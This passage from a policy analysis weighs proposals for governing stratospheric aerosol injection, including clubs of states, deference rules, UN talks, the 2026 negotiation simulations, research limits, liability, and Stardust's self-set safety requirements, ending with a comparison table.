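The five-country example shows why. If the three countries that want the most cooling form a club and decide by majority, they choose 1.5°C of cooling. If they admit the other two, the majority choice falls to 1°C. Two of the three founders would be worse off, so they would vote to keep the other two out. The excluded countries might respond with sanctions or counter-geoengineering, so a club could replace one country acting alone with a confrontation between blocs.

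An open club, which any country could join on equal terms, would be fairer, but its founders would have to give up some control. They might agree to that only if they needed the newcomers' airbases or feared their opposition.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed a principle of conformity to counter the unilateralist's curse. A government that thought SAI was wise could discuss the evidence with those that disagreed, lower its confidence in its own view, or agree to act only if enough of the others approved.

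Even a weak version could make a mistaken start much less likely. In the example of ten governments that each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging SAI wise, requiring one other government to agree would cut the chance of a mistaken start from 40% to about 9%, and requiring two others would cut it to about 1%. The benefit would be smaller if the governments tended to make the same mistakes.

Too much deference would cause the opposite error of rejecting SAI when it is wise. If SAI were wise and each of ten governments had an independent 70% chance of recognising this, all ten would agree to go ahead only about 3% of the time. The number of governments that must agree should therefore depend on whether a mistaken start would be worse than a mistaken refusal, the same comparison that sets the required share in Weitzman's vote.

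Deference works only on governments that worry they may be wrong, so it would not prevent free driving.

### The UN Environment Assembly

Governments have so far failed to agree even to commission a report on geoengineering, a much earlier step than jointly choosing a temperature. The UN Environment Assembly, which is open to all UN members, normally acts by consensus, so a few determined countries can block a resolution.

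In 2019, Switzerland and about ten other countries asked the assembly to order an assessment of geoengineering and how to govern it. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the plan, and Switzerland withdrew it. In 2024, Switzerland led a proposal for an expert group on SRM, but the proposal also failed to win consensus. This time, some of the opposing governments wanted tighter restrictions. The campaigners for non-use credit Pacific island states with preventing a permissive resolution.

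Governments that want to keep their options open and governments that want a ban can both prefer no resolution to a compromise. Those that want to keep their options open fear that even an expert group might lead to international rules, while those that want a ban fear it might make SRM look like a normal policy option. Talks on emissions are not going much better. The UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without agreement on its main decision, and many of the same governments would have to negotiate a global non-use treaty or a voting system.

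### The 2026 negotiation exercises

Researchers ran three two-day crisis simulations to test what might happen in more serious negotiations. Danielle Young of the University of Leeds led the simulations, with colleagues from Queen Mary University of London and Imperial College London. The 35 participants, who included academics, campaigners and policy specialists, played governments and other actors with their own aims and red lines.

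None of the three exercises produced an agreement on how to govern SAI. ARIA, which funded them, reports that rivalry and sovereignty drove the talks more than concern about the climate. Some players exploited the unclear boundary between research and deployment to protect experiments in their own countries. Other players often overlooked the scientific representatives, especially early on, and misinformation spread unchecked. Countries that could not produce or check evidence negotiated at a disadvantage.

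The failure of all three simulated talks is weak evidence about real diplomacy. A few dozen people playing roles cannot reproduce the months of private bargaining that come before a treaty, and the organisers deliberately gave the players conflicts like today's. *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a conference session on the method, describes the workshops as a way to investigate decisions in "non-ideal scenarios". The exercises are more useful for showing where talks get stuck, and the trouble over defining research is a serious warning for anyone who wants a moratorium that allows experiments.

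The same ARIA-funded project produced four scenarios set in 2036, with help from more than 250 people. In one, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere and nobody can check the claim. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) concludes that independent monitoring would be useful whatever a government thinks of SAI. Its experts also judged deployment defensible only alongside faster emissions cuts and a credible plan for ending the cooling.

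ARIA concludes from this work that the world needs more independent research and expertise. ARIA funds SRM research, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The simulations suggest that better evidence would help governments check one another's claims but would not give them the same goals.

### Limits on experiments and disclosure

Rules for research are easier to introduce than a global treaty, because a university, funding agency or city can adopt them. The US National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) discusses a code of conduct and a public registry of research. The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, proposes full disclosure of funding and a separation between those who fund research and those who make decisions about it, according to the science policy news service AIP.

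*The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) describes two cancelled American experiments that show why a limit on size is not enough. In one, Harvard researchers planned to release a few kilograms of material from a high-altitude balloon, less than an ordinary flight emits. Harvard created an independent advisory committee for the project only in 2019, five years after the researchers first proposed it. The researchers called off an equipment test in Sweden in 2021 after Indigenous Sami leaders objected, and abandoned the project in March 2024.

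In Alameda, California, a team led by the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier. The team had checked that the experiment was legal, but local officials and residents did not learn its full scope until it had begun. The city council stopped it, although independent studies found no danger to health or the environment. People objected partly to who had made the decision and where the research might lead, and limiting the amount of salt could not address either concern.

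Talati served on Harvard's committee and now sits on the one that oversees ARIA's experiments. She also founded the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), which is working with the American Geophysical Union and other groups to build a voluntary system for governing research. She knows the problem well and has a professional stake in that system.

Voluntary rules bind only those who accept them. In the absence of specific laws, academics and campaign groups have proposed more and more voluntary principles (Brent, Simon and McDonald 2024). Talati notes that ARIA's committee can oversee only research that ARIA funds. Careful public projects may therefore face the closest scrutiny while a secretive company faces none. In *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, DSG's report on the October 2026 Reykjavik summit, Talati and a colleague write that some participants pushed to move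 faster with fewer constraints.

Research rules could prevent some errors, by revealing early that a particle is harmful or by requiring scientists to publish unfavorable results. They would have little effect on a government that had already decided to deploy stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI).

### Monitoring and liability

The Centre for Future Generations has proposed satellite monitoring of tests and a public registry of research and funding. These measures would help enforce almost any agreement, but they could not reveal an operator's motive or prove that spraying had caused a drought.

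The difficulty of proving the cause also makes it harder to hold operators liable for damage. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite is liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. Canada could collect the debris and show where it came from, but a farmer whose rain failed would have no comparable evidence that geoengineering was responsible.

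Horton and Keith suggested in 2019 that countries in favour of SRM could fund insurance that pays out whenever the weather passes an agreed limit, whatever the cause. If rainfall dropped to 70% of normal, for instance, a country would receive money without having to prove that the spraying was responsible. This could reduce anger over ordinary droughts that people wrongly blamed on the programme, but it could also become very expensive because the fund would be paying for natural disasters too. Insurance is better suited to preventing quarrels than to covering a global catastrophe, for which no fund could compensate.

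### Stardust's safety requirements

The most detailed engineering proposal comes from the company with perhaps the most to gain from it. In April 2026, Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, suggested standards for any SAI system. All eight authors work at Stardust, which had raised $75 million to develop its own particle and the equipment to spread and monitor it. Their main limits are:

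- The programme should change the average amount of ozone overhead by no more than about 0.3%.
- It should warm the lower stratosphere over the tropics by no more than 1.5°C.
- Operators should be able to predict its effect on the energy balance of each region to within 10%, and to change the pattern of cooling within about a month.
- They should control the effect on each hemisphere to within 0.2 watts per square metre. Waxman and colleagues estimate that an imbalance of this size would move the tropical rain belt by about 0.2 degrees of latitude, or some 20 km, and change monsoon rainfall by about 0.7%.
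- Most of the cooling effect should disappear within about a year if the flights stop, and nearly all of it within five.

Other scientists can criticise these numbers more precisely than they can vague promises of "responsible" research. The last limit would also rule out any particle that stayed up for decades. But the limits cover only the particles and the energy balance, so a programme could meet every requirement and still cause a famine. There are no limits on drought because nobody can yet predict the regional climate well enough to set reliable ones.

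Several limits are weaker than they look. Waxman and colleagues acknowledge that the ozone limit is slightly below the smallest trend scientists can currently measure, so an operator could exceed it without anyone being sure. They also want operators to be able to phase out the cooling over "years to a decade" to avoid a termination shock. At 0.2°C of warming per decade, even a decade is long enough to phase out only 0.2°C of cooling.

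The proposed pilot phase shows how hard it is to separate research from deployment. In its second stage, the programme would reduce the energy reaching the Earth by about 0.3 watts per square metre, similar to the change over the Sun's 11-year cycle. If 1°C of cooling requires a reduction of about 1.2 watts per square metre, the pilot would eventually cool the planet by about a quarter of a degree. Most governments would reasonably call that deployment, and cooling on this scale supports Wewerinke-Singh's argument that testing the climate effects means imposing them on everyone.

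The requirements might also help Stardust commercially. Besides the global ozone limit, Waxman and colleagues propose limiting ozone loss at high latitudes in spring to roughly 1%. A large sulphate programme could exceed that limit, since the models that Niemeier and Timmreck cited showed polar losses of about 5%. Sulphate is cheap and anyone can use it, whereas Stardust hopes to patent its particle. Protecting ozone is a good aim whoever proposes it, but a company should not decide which losses are acceptable when its decision could exclude its main competitor.

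Whether greater control would make the technology safer depends on who operates it. Fine control over latitude could help a well-meaning operator keep the hemispheres in balance, but it could also help a hostile one unbalance them.

Stardust's staff have also argued for better measurement. Kushnir, who co-wrote the safety proposal with seven others, argued in a December 2026 article that engineered particles could help to build the necessary tools. One idea in the safety proposal is to tag particles so that observers can trace them to the time and place of their release. This could settle some disputes about who released which particles, but a government acting in secret would be unlikely to tag its own.

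### A company writing its own rules

Stardust published a set of guiding principles at the same time, on matters such as transparency and international cooperation. In an announcement to colleagues, Stardust (2026) said that outside experts had helped develop them and that the public could use them to hold the company accountable. It also promised to disclose within months what its particle was made of.

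DSG's *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* objects that Stardust wrote these rules for itself, after years of work largely in secret, and that nobody independent checks whether it follows them. DSG mainly fears that people will start asking whether Stardust meets its own standards instead of who should set them. DSG is promoting a rival system, but its criticism doesn't depend on that system being better.

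In April, other specialists made similar points in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*. Marianna Linz, head of research at Reflective, a non-profit that aims to speed up SAI research, found many of the principles reasonable but said that Stardust was clearly violating its commitment to transparency. She also called some of the safety limits "somewhat arbitrary". Janos Pasztor, who wrote a 2024 governance report that Stardust endorsed, welcomed the new details but wanted to know how the company would put each principle into practice. In May, Stardust published preprints that partly address the complaint about secrecy but do not create an independent regulator.

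*Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Stardust's leaders say they would allow its technology to be used only if a national government decided that it was safe and necessary. This would keep the decision away from investors. But because only one government would have to agree, the promise offers no protection from a country acting alone, and the company would still have a financial reason to find a willing customer. *Governance recommendations for Stardust* (Pasztor) recommends making any patents available to governments, perhaps by letting them buy the rights. That would weaken the profit motive, but it could also increase the number of countries able to start a programme.

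### How the proposals compare

The judgements below assume that governments adopt each proposal and that most of them comply.

| Proposal | Hostile use | Unilateral action | Error | Abrupt termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use agreement | Little direct effect, but no fleet to seize | Restrains members; outsiders remain free | Prevents it while the ban holds; a country that broke the ban would know less | Prevents it while the ban holds |
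| Moratorium with governed research | Little effect | Restrains members, if they agree on what counts as research | Delays deployment while scientists learn more | Prevents it while the moratorium holds |
| Supermajority vote | None | Works only if others enforce the result | Makes extreme cooling less likely | Could cause it unless the rules limit the speed of cuts |
| Club of states | Makes a takeover harder | Restrains members but may provoke outsiders | Members check one another but may ignore harm elsewhere | Strong protection if several members can keep flying |
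| Deference to the group | None | Restrains mistaken governments, not selfish ones | Strong protection if governments judge independently | None |
| Experiment limits and disclosure | Little effect | Little effect on a determined government | Catches some problems early | None |
| Monitoring | Gives warning but cannot prove motive | Makes cheating easier to detect | Tracks particles quickly, climate effects slowly | Gives early warning that the layer is thinning |
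| Liability or insurance | None | Makes acting alone more expensive | Compensates for limited damage | Little effect |
| Safety and controllability requirements | None; finer control could help an attacker | None | Reduces ozone loss and imbalance, but sets no limit on drought | Allows a gradual end but cannot keep the aircraft flying |
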